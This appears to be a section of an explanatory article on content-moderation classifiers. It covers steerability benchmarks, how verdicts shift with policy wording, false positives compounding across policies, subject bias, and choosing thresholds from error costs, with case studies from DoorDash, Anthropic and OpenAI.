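### Measuring steerability

F1 doesn't show whether a verdict changes when the policy does. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the previous generation, defines steerability as the ability to follow different policy stances on the same content. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that steerability had no well-defined metric and no benchmark. Zentropi has since built a benchmark. The next table combines average F1 from the model card with the scores in Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) and the launch post.

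| Model | Steerability | Average F1 on held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | 0.52 |

F1 and steerability measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b have the same F1, but their steerability differs by 0.21. CoPE-B-A4B has the highest F1 in the table but is barely more steerable than Jev. Llama Guard 4 reaches an F1 of 0.52, even though its verdicts hardly follow the policy.

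These figures come from a vendor, Zentropi, using its own benchmark, and its new model does well. Zentropi did at least publish a table in which another company's model ranks first, but the ranking would be more convincing if someone else had produced it.

The most detailed test by another group is *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,000 prompts about 265 images. Each image appears under seven or eight sets of policies on average. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others. For example, a medical policy might permit nudity in an educational image, while a family policy forbids it.

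To label the images, the team had three vision models record facts about each one, such as exposed body parts or a medical setting, and took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy's rule to those facts. Because the facts stay the same, an image's label changes between two prompts only because of a specific difference in the rules.

Their metric, the Policy Shift Score (PSS), compares pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair show the same image and concern the same type of risk, but one policy forbids the image and the other permits it. The model gets credit only if both verdicts are right. With G as the set of groups, each holding one image and one type of risk, the score is

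$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts right}}{\text{all pairs in } g}$$

Suppose three policies forbid an image and two permit it, which gives six pairs. A model that always blocks gets three of the five verdicts right and has an F1 of 75%, but its PSS is 0. A model that wrongly blocks the image under one of the permitting policies and makes no other mistakes has a PSS of 50%.

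| Model | Average F1 | Average PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GPT-5.4 has a lower F1 than the first two models but a far higher PSS. About half of the prompts should be blocked, so a model that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 67%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to this on one half of the benchmark, with an accuracy of 50.0%, an F1 of 65.9% and a PSS of 2.0%.

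Llama Guard 4 does very badly in both studies, which supports that part of Zentropi's ranking. But Song and colleagues didn't test CoPE, PolicyLM or Jev, and like Zentropi, they ranked their own model first. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) announced a workshop for October 27 where moderators could try their own rules on several open models, including PolicyLM. With three to five examples per person, the session can reveal interesting disagreements but can't produce a reliable score.

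PSS is computed from verdicts, so it can understate how well a graded score follows the policy. If a model gives an image 0.97 under the forbidding policy and 0.80 under the permitting one, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it both times and the pair counts as a failure. But the score was higher under the forbidding policy, and a threshold of 0.90 would give both correct verdicts. For models that return scores, it is worth reporting both how often the score is higher under the forbidding policy and how often the threshold falls between the two scores.

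PolicyShiftGuard's training makes use of this difference. Let q⁺ be a prompt with a forbidding policy, q⁻ the same image with a permitting policy, s the model's score for "unsafe" and m a chosen margin. One part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\bigr)$$

This part of the loss is zero when the forbidding policy's score is at least m higher than the other policy's score. If m is 0.5 and the scores are 0.97 and 0.80 respectively, this part is 0.33.

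The ablations are relevant to CoPE's central idea. After a first stage of training on varied policies, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 72.9%. Adding matched pairs with opposite labels raised this to 76.9% with the pair loss but lowered it to 59.2% without it. So contradictory examples alone did not help at this stage, although the model had already learned much of the task in the first stage.

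The second stage lowered PSS from 83.1% to 73.8% on policies from the families used in training, but raised it from 57.5% to 70.4% on policies held out from training. The held-out result is the relevant one for an operator who writes a policy from scratch.

Written reasoning raised the average PSS of an untuned Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. The versions of PolicyShiftGuard trained to give only a verdict did better than those trained to reason first.

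Small text models may have more trouble with single clauses. The documentation for PolicyLM-1B warns that the model's verdicts depend mostly on the content, so changing one rule shouldn't be expected to flip a verdict. Baseten tells operators to "Enforce whole policies, not single-clause edits." The 1.7-billion-parameter version may handle such edits better. A moderator can test this by writing ten posts that one exception permits, deleting the exception and counting how many scores rise.

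### Same rule, different words

A steerable score should change when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Keeping the score stable under rewording is hard. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite Palla and colleagues, who found that prompted models gave inconsistent moderation verdicts after minor changes in phrasing. The procedure Chakrabarti and colleagues used suggests the same difficulty, since it took rounds of revision to make two versions of one policy agree.

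Even the standard they accepted allows some disagreement. Suppose two wordings of the same rules each flag 100 posts, and 90 of those posts are flagged by both. The F1 between the two sets is exactly 0.90, but 20 of the 110 posts flagged by either wording get different verdicts.

The best wording also depends on the model. From CoPE-A-9B to CoPE-B-A4B, average F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.81, but F1 on sexual content fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Zentropi says a policy that better matches the operator's labels can fix this drop, and recommends revising old policies for the new model. Thresholds also need to be replaced, because CoPE-B is more confident on average than CoPE-A.

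Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes a tool the company now sells for automatically improving a policy's wording. The tool writes many revisions of the policy, with new phrasings, clauses and exceptions, tests each one on the customer's labelled data and keeps the best ones. This is practical because the model needs no retraining between revisions. Fitting the policy text to the data also carries the usual risk of overfitting.

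For example, if 50 wordings are all 85% accurate and are tested on 200 labelled posts, chance alone would make the best one appear about 91% accurate, assuming the wordings make independent errors. Real wordings share most of their errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but the operator should still measure the best wording on posts that the tool did not use. Someone should also read the winning policy, because a clause that improves agreement with the 200 labels may add a rule the platform never decided on.

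Inverting the question is a stronger test than rephrasing it, and Jev's probabilities for a question and its opposite did not reliably add up to 1. CoPE-B-A4B avoids part of this problem by using a fixed instruction to judge whether the content meets the criteria, so the operator edits only the policy. CoPE-B-S1 lets the operator write the question and describe both answers. With that model, it is safer to have "true" mean a violation and to test any other arrangement before using it.

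Sensitivity to wording also complicates research that uses these models to compare rules. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg has CoPE judge the same statements under 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules, dating from 2022 to 2026. Karg attributes any change in verdict between versions to the change in the rule, but some of these changes could come from phrasing alone. Karg leaves out versions that were only reworded, though they would make a good control. If verdicts also change between two wordings of the same rule, a change between two different rules is weaker evidence that the difference in substance caused it. Karg warns that the model can misread a rule, and links each verdict to the text.

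### Twelve policies at once

Cheap extra questions encourage operators to check every post against every policy, and the errors add up. Suppose each of twelve policies has a false positive rate of 1%, and the system flags a post if any policy's score reaches its threshold. If the errors are independent, the share of permitted posts it wrongly flags is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{12} = 0.114$$

So about 11% of permitted posts get a wrong flag, and 23% would with the full 26 policies. For twelve policies, the rate can be as low as 1% if they all wrongly flag the same posts, or as high as 12% if no two wrongly flag the same post. Overlapping rules such as hate speech and harassment will share some mistakes, so the real rate is probably between the two.

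The higher false positive rate sharply reduces precision when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break at least one rule, and the system catches 90 of them. At an overall false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 permitted posts, and precision is 48%. At 11.4%, it flags about 1,125 permitted posts, and precision drops to 7%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of the twelve policies would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, or one wrong flag in 1,200 permitted posts.

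Many systems reduce the separate scores to one by taking the highest. PolicyLM-1B, in its mode for custom policies, flags a post when the highest category score reaches a threshold. The highest score ranks posts reasonably well, but, as with Shieldstral's separate scores, it tends to underestimate the probability that a post breaks at least one rule, and the gap can grow with the number of policies. If a borderline post has a calibrated score of 0.10 on each of twelve policies, the highest score is still 0.10, but the probability of at least one violation is 0.72 if the violations are independent.

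Such a score can be far from a probability, as PolicyLM-1B's thresholds show. The default for custom policies is 0.115, and a stricter setting for fewer false flags is 0.435. Baseten explains that the raw scores are compressed and that a threshold of 0.5 would miss too many violations.

One default threshold can't suit every number of categories, though, because each added category makes the whole system stricter. If a permitted post has a 1% chance of reaching 0.115 in any one category, a policy with two categories wrongly flags about 2% of permitted posts and one with twelve flags 11%, again assuming independence.

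An operator who wants the probability of any violation can treat the highest score as a new score, label a sample of posts for "breaks at least one rule" and recalibrate on those labels. The operator can also ask the model for an overall judgment directly. PolicyLM-1B gives one for its built-in harm categories. In the sample output for a question about making a bomb at home, the overall score is 0.91 and the violence score is 0.44. The separate scores still help a reviewer see which rule to look at.

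### When the subject moves the score

A score can also respond to something the policy never mentions. Researchers test for this by keeping the policy fixed and changing one detail of the content that should make no difference. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reports such a test by the company Hirundo. It used 496 pairs of requests, each matching a request about China with one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. Decision models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each request should be restricted.

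| Model | Average extra restriction for the China request |
|---|---|
| d3 (vLLM Semantic Router) | +23.1 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 (Perplexity) | +16.0 |
| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | +15.8 |
| Gemini Decision 1 (Google) | +5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | −0.2 |

A gap of 16 points can easily change a decision. If a request about another country scores 0.40, the matching request about China would score 0.56 with an average gap, and a threshold of 0.5 would block only the request about China.

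Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an adapter that removes China-related restrictions from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. It also wrote the test and decided which requests were comparable. The result is more credible than this suggests because the request pairs are public, so the vendors can rerun the test, and because OpenAI's model scored almost zero on them, which would be surprising if the China requests were plainly more dangerous.

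Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' own data. Hirundo's adapter changes only the Qwen part of each model and cut the gap by 46% to 82%, so Qwen must account for much of it. But two models built on the same 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen had gaps of +1.3 and +11.0 without the adapter, so what the vendors added, or how they phrased the question, evidently matters too.

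The repair had little effect on accuracy, and no model lost more than a point on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests. A model can also have a good benchmark average and still treat one subject differently from the rest. PolicyLM and CoPE were not among the 17 models that Hirundo repaired. A platform can run the same kind of check on any model by taking its own posts, swapping the country, religion or political party in each, and comparing the scores of the two versions under the same policy.

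## Choosing the threshold: DoorDash, Anthropic and OpenAI

Even if a score is calibrated and follows the policy, the operator still has to decide how high it must be before the software acts.

### The cost rule

Let C_b be the cost of blocking a permitted post and C_m the cost of missing a violation. If a post has probability p of being a violation, blocking it costs (1 − p)C_b on average, and allowing it costs pC_m. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

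$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is Shieldstral's default. An operator who considers a wrong block four times as bad as a miss should use 0.8.

The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so the operator doesn't have to put a number on each one. It can decide how many permitted posts it would accept losing to stop one violation. If it would accept losing nine, the threshold is 0.1, because one in ten posts with that score is a violation.

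The base rate doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it. Scores calibrated on a different stream need the odds correction first. If the scores aren't calibrated at all, the rule still gives the probability at which to act, but the operator has to find the score that corresponds to it. On the election tweets, a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2, so an operator who wanted to act at a probability of 0.2 would have needed a score threshold of about 0.7.

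### Fitting a threshold to labelled posts

With uncalibrated scores, the operator can compute the total penalty for mistakes on labelled posts at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. In the earlier example of ten invented posts, A to J, a miss has a penalty of 9 and a wrong block has a penalty of 1. A threshold of 0.21 catches all five violations and blocks three permitted posts, for a total penalty of 3. Raising the threshold to 0.64 avoids two of the wrong blocks but misses post H, which increases the total to 10.

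Half of those ten posts are violations, but on a platform where only 1% of posts are, each permitted post in the sample represents 99 times as many real posts as each violation does, so each wrong block has to count 99 times. With the same model and the same penalty for each kind of error, the threshold with the lowest total penalty is then 0.85, which misses two violations and blocks no permitted posts.

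Operators who can't agree on how to weigh false positives against missed violations often set a target instead. Precision is a natural target for automatic blocking, where an operator might choose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of flagged posts are violations. A first filter needs a recall target, such as the highest threshold that still catches 95% of violations. The operator of a chatbot whose users notice every wrong refusal might limit the false positive rate to 1% by setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of permitted items exceed.

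These targets need different labels. Precision is the easiest to check because only posts above the threshold need labels. To measure recall, the operator also has to find the violations below the threshold, where they are rare. Permitted posts are plentiful, but a strict false positive target depends on the few that score highest. With 1,000 permitted posts and a limit of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%.

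### Precision when violations are rare

Suppose a platform carries a million messages a day and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, break the policy. A model with a recall of 90% catches 4,500. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 permitted messages. Its precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or 31%.

The next table keeps the recall and false positive rate fixed and changes only the base rate.

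| Base rate | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

A developer who tested this model on equal numbers of violations and permitted messages would report 99% precision. To reach even 90% precision on the platform with the same recall, the model could wrongly flag no more than 500 messages a day, a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

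A precision of 31% can still be acceptable if a miss is much worse than a wrong block. With a miss counted as nine times as bad, blocking all 14,450 flagged messages causes 9,950 wrong blocks and prevents 4,500 misses, which are as bad as 40,500 wrong blocks. But precision is an average over everything the system flags, whereas the cost rule applies to the messages right at the threshold. If the 5,000 lowest-scoring flagged messages contain only 200 violations, blocking them causes 4,800 wrong blocks and prevents 200 misses, which are only as bad as 1,800 wrong blocks. A higher threshold would then be better, even though blocking every flagged message is better than blocking none.

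The same problem arises with OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse images, although it estimates whether an image contains one fixed kind of content and is not a language model that reads a policy. On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published an accompanying model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card is the first for a classifier of this kind and explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. Operators need to know this when they set thresholds and decide how many reviewers to hire.

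One way to avoid the base-rate problem is to compare two classifiers on the same traffic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, of which about 200 would be abusive, and wrong flags would fall from 800 to about 320.

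Results from two early users are harder to compare because the companies have different traffic and counted different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI banned someone in one of every four flagged cases.

A single target for recall can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Suppose 10% of abusive images are in the first group and recall on the rest is 88%. Overall recall is then just over 85%, so an operator with a target of 85% would see nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold for every image would catch more of the missed ones, but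 it would also send reviewers more permitted images.

### A middle band for reviewers

A human reviewer gives the operator a third option besides blocking and allowing. Let r be the cost of one review, and assume that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than allowing the post when r < pC_m, and cheaper than blocking it when r < (1 − p)C_b. The operator should therefore send a post to a reviewer when

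$$\frac{r}{C_m} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_b}$$

With C_b = 1, C_m = 9 and r = 0.2, the review band runs from 0.022 to 0.80. The threshold for automatic blocking rises from 0.1 to 0.80 because doubtful cases now go to reviewers. More expensive reviews narrow the band, and at r = 0.9 its two ends meet at 0.1, the threshold without reviewers.

Human review costs wages and can also harm reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks for people who see large amounts of abuse material. OpenAI approves organizations for its image classifier only if they can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit. Fewer wrong flags therefore also reduce reviewers' exposure.

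The band also has to match the number of reviewers. In the example with a million messages, suppose the system automatically blocks the 3,000 highest-scoring flagged messages, 95% of which are violations. That leaves 11,450 for review, including 1,650 violations (14%). If one person can check 600 messages a day, the platform needs about 19 reviewers. With only ten, it would have to raise the lower threshold and miss more violations.

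### SafeChat: a language model in the middle band

The food delivery company DoorDash checks chat messages with a system called SafeChat, which sends doubtful ones to a language model. The customer and the courier (a "Dasher") are talking while the order is on its way, so DoorDash can't hold a message until a person has read it. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes two versions of the system, each a cascade in which cheap models handle the clear cases and pass the rest to more expensive ones.

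The first version had three stages. A free moderation service with an extremely low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, cheap language model checked the rest and left only 0.2% of messages for a slower, more precise one. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points to train its own small model, which replaced the first two stages. This model returns a safe score and an unsafe score that add up to 1, and it decides 99.8% of messages on its own.

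Pereira says in a 2026 talk, also titled *SafeChat*, that a message moves on to the language model if its unsafe score is above 0.5. DoorDash handles more than 4 million chat messages a day, and a call to a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds, so checking every message with one would be too slow and too expensive.

That threshold looks high for a first filter. Missing a threat is much worse than taking an unnecessary second look, so the cost rule would put the first threshold far below 0.5. DoorDash doesn't claim that the unsafe score is calibrated, but if it were, the filter would clear messages with a 49% chance of being unsafe. But the first training set contained mostly very bad messages and harmless ones, which made the model almost binary. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 give much the same decisions. DoorDash later added examples of intermediate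 severity to make the scores more gradual, which also made the choice of threshold more important. Pereira advises learning from the data which scores need a second look and moving the threshold when necessary.

The first stage also limits the recall of the whole cascade. If it forwards 90% of violations and the language model recognises 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and no improvement to the language model can raise that above 90%. DoorDash had this problem with abbreviations. The small model cleared unsafe messages containing them, so those messages never reached the language model, which might have interpreted them correctly. Pereira had to collect unsafe messages with abbreviations and retrain the small model, which is now in its ninth version.

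DoorDash's system may have low recall. An early analysis found that a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe, yet only 0.2% of messages reached the language model in the 2025 system. If 1% were unsafe, at least four fifths of those would never have reached it. Some of the gap may be swearing, which DoorDash can censor without using the language model. The talk also gives the share reaching the language model more loosely, as "less than 10%", so the current system may pass on more.

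The language model doesn't return a verdict. It rates each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, and these ratings measure severity, not probability. Under one rule from 2025, a Dasher could cancel the order if a customer's message scored 4 or more in at least two categories. That rule alone wouldn't cover a serious threat in polite language. In the talk, the response depends on how severe the message is:

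| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | swearing | censor the word and deliver the message |
| Medium | an insult | block the message |
| High | a threat | block it and offer a free cancellation |
| Very high | – | block it, cancel the order and warn the sender |

Before a new pipeline goes live, a DoorDash team can backtest it by running it on old messages and having a person mark each result right or wrong. The team can test the whole pipeline or a single step. Pereira recommends about 1,000 examples, because people who had to label more started giving careless answers.

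A sample of 1,000 examples can reveal gross errors but is too small to measure rare ones. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen messages that the filter had cleared and found no violations, the true share of violations among cleared messages could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3 divided by the sample size. At 4 million messages a day, that would be up to 12,000 missed violations daily. As with recalibration, the team could reduce the number of labels needed by sampling more heavily where it matters, here just below the threshold, and weighting those examples to correct for the oversampling.

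DoorDash reports about 50% fewer low- and medium-severity safety incidents since the launch. There was no control group, so other changes in the same period may have contributed. But unlike precision and recall, the number of incidents measures harm to people.

### Anthropic: a threshold on an unfinished answer

A chatbot's answer appears word by word, so a filter that waited for the full text would delay every reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. The team wrote a constitution of rules on permitted and restricted content, for example about chemical weapons. They had a language model generate examples from these rules, then trained the classifiers on the examples. When the rules change, the team generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, whereas a Shieldstral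 operator would only edit the prompt.

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If t₁ to t_T′ are the tokens written up to that point, the score is

$$P(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_{T'})$$

The software stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds the threshold. Training compares the score at every position with the label of the full text, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

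The team could use each score directly or take the highest score so far. Suppose the scores at four points in an answer are 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.20. The highest scores so far are 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, the software stops the answer at the third point, so the score never drops to 0.20. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the highest score so far improved performance because it matches how the system works in use.

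An operator of this kind of system has to choose the threshold based on how often it wrongly stops whole answers. If a permitted answer has 1,000 tokens and each has an independent 0.001% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, about 1% of such answers would stop early. The actual rate would be lower because neighbouring scores are similar, but an operator who looked only at the error rate per token would still badly underestimate how many users see an interrupted answer. The operator can instead record the highest score in each of many permitted answers and set the threshold from those.

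Sharma and colleagues treat a low false positive rate as one of the requirements for using such a system. Their improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype refused considerably more requests because the team had prioritized catching harmful content.

When violations are very rare, measuring refusals on live traffic requires almost no labels. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, at least 0.37 of the 0.38 points must be wrong refusals, whatever the recall. An operator that tolerates wrong refusals for 0.4% of requests can therefore set the threshold at the score that 0.4% of ordinary traffic exceeds. This controls the false positive rate but does not measure how many violations the system misses.

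*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that is also a cascade. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already computed internally, so it adds very little computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that judges the question and the answer together. The two stages have different jobs, as at DoorDash. The first can raise many false alarms because the second checks them before the user notices anything. The paper reports refusals during the first week on real traffic.

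A cascade saves a lot of money only if the first stage clears most of the traffic. If the small model costs 1 per item and the large one 100, sending 10% of items to the large model costs 11 per item on average, but sending 60% costs 61. The guide that Ponak and colleagues introduced with PolicyLM covers this choice, including when a single model is better.

### A threshold for each category

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each kind of violation because the costs differ. An operator might block threats at 0.1, spam at 0.5 and mild insults only at 0.8. Uncalibrated scores are another reason for separate thresholds, since a score of 0.3 can mean a high risk in one category and a low risk in another.

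Most moderation services allow this. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists a yes-or-no flag and a score for every category, so a customer can use OpenAI's decisions or apply its own thresholds to the scores. Mistral lets customers of its hosted moderation model, a different product from Shieldstral, set a threshold for each category. In the documentation's example, the thresholds for sexual content and self-harm are both 0.1. A request scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, and the system blocks it because of the first score. If those scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.1 would mean the operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrong block.

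Each additional threshold needs its own labelled examples, and wrong flags add up across categories. An operator with few labels may do better with two or three thresholds, each shared by categories where mistakes have similar consequences, than with a dozen separate thresholds based on a handful of violations each.

### When to refit

A threshold is valid for one combination of model, policy text and traffic. If any of them changes, the operator has to check the threshold again.

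Model changes are the easiest to notice. Mistral has deprecated the moderation model in the example above and tells customers to move to a successor, which splits the category "dangerous and criminal content" into two and adds a category for jailbreaking. An old threshold of 0.1 for the combined category has no exact equivalent in the new model. The operator can run both models on the same labelled posts and choose new thresholds that meet the old target. Without labels, it can at least match the share of traffic the old model flagged, which keeps reviewers' workload the same but doesn't guarantee that they see the right posts.

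A change in the policy can also make the old labels wrong. DoorDash found that most complaints reaching its staff were about disrespect, which its categories didn't cover, and added a score for it. A rude message that reviewers had correctly marked as permitted might now be a violation. A new threshold fitted to the old labels would tend to let such messages through.

Changes in traffic are harder to see. If the base rate in the example with a million messages falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the number of flags drops only from 14,450 to 10,890, but precision falls from 31% to 8%. An operator who watches only the number of flags could mistake this for a small drop in message volume. The share of flags that reviewers confirm shows the change much more clearly.

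Reviewers also need a regular random sample of cleared posts, because they can't find missed violations by confirming flags. DoorDash learns about many misses from support cases, but these include only the messages that someone reported.

A company can test new thresholds before acting on the results. DoorDash sent every image through an outside service for two weeks while people checked the flagged images and a sample of the others. The service produced too many false positives, so DoorDash chose another model with narrower categories and adjusted its thresholds over several rounds of manual review. For phone calls, DoorDash had people review the flagged conversations until the results were reliable, and only then let the software end a call.
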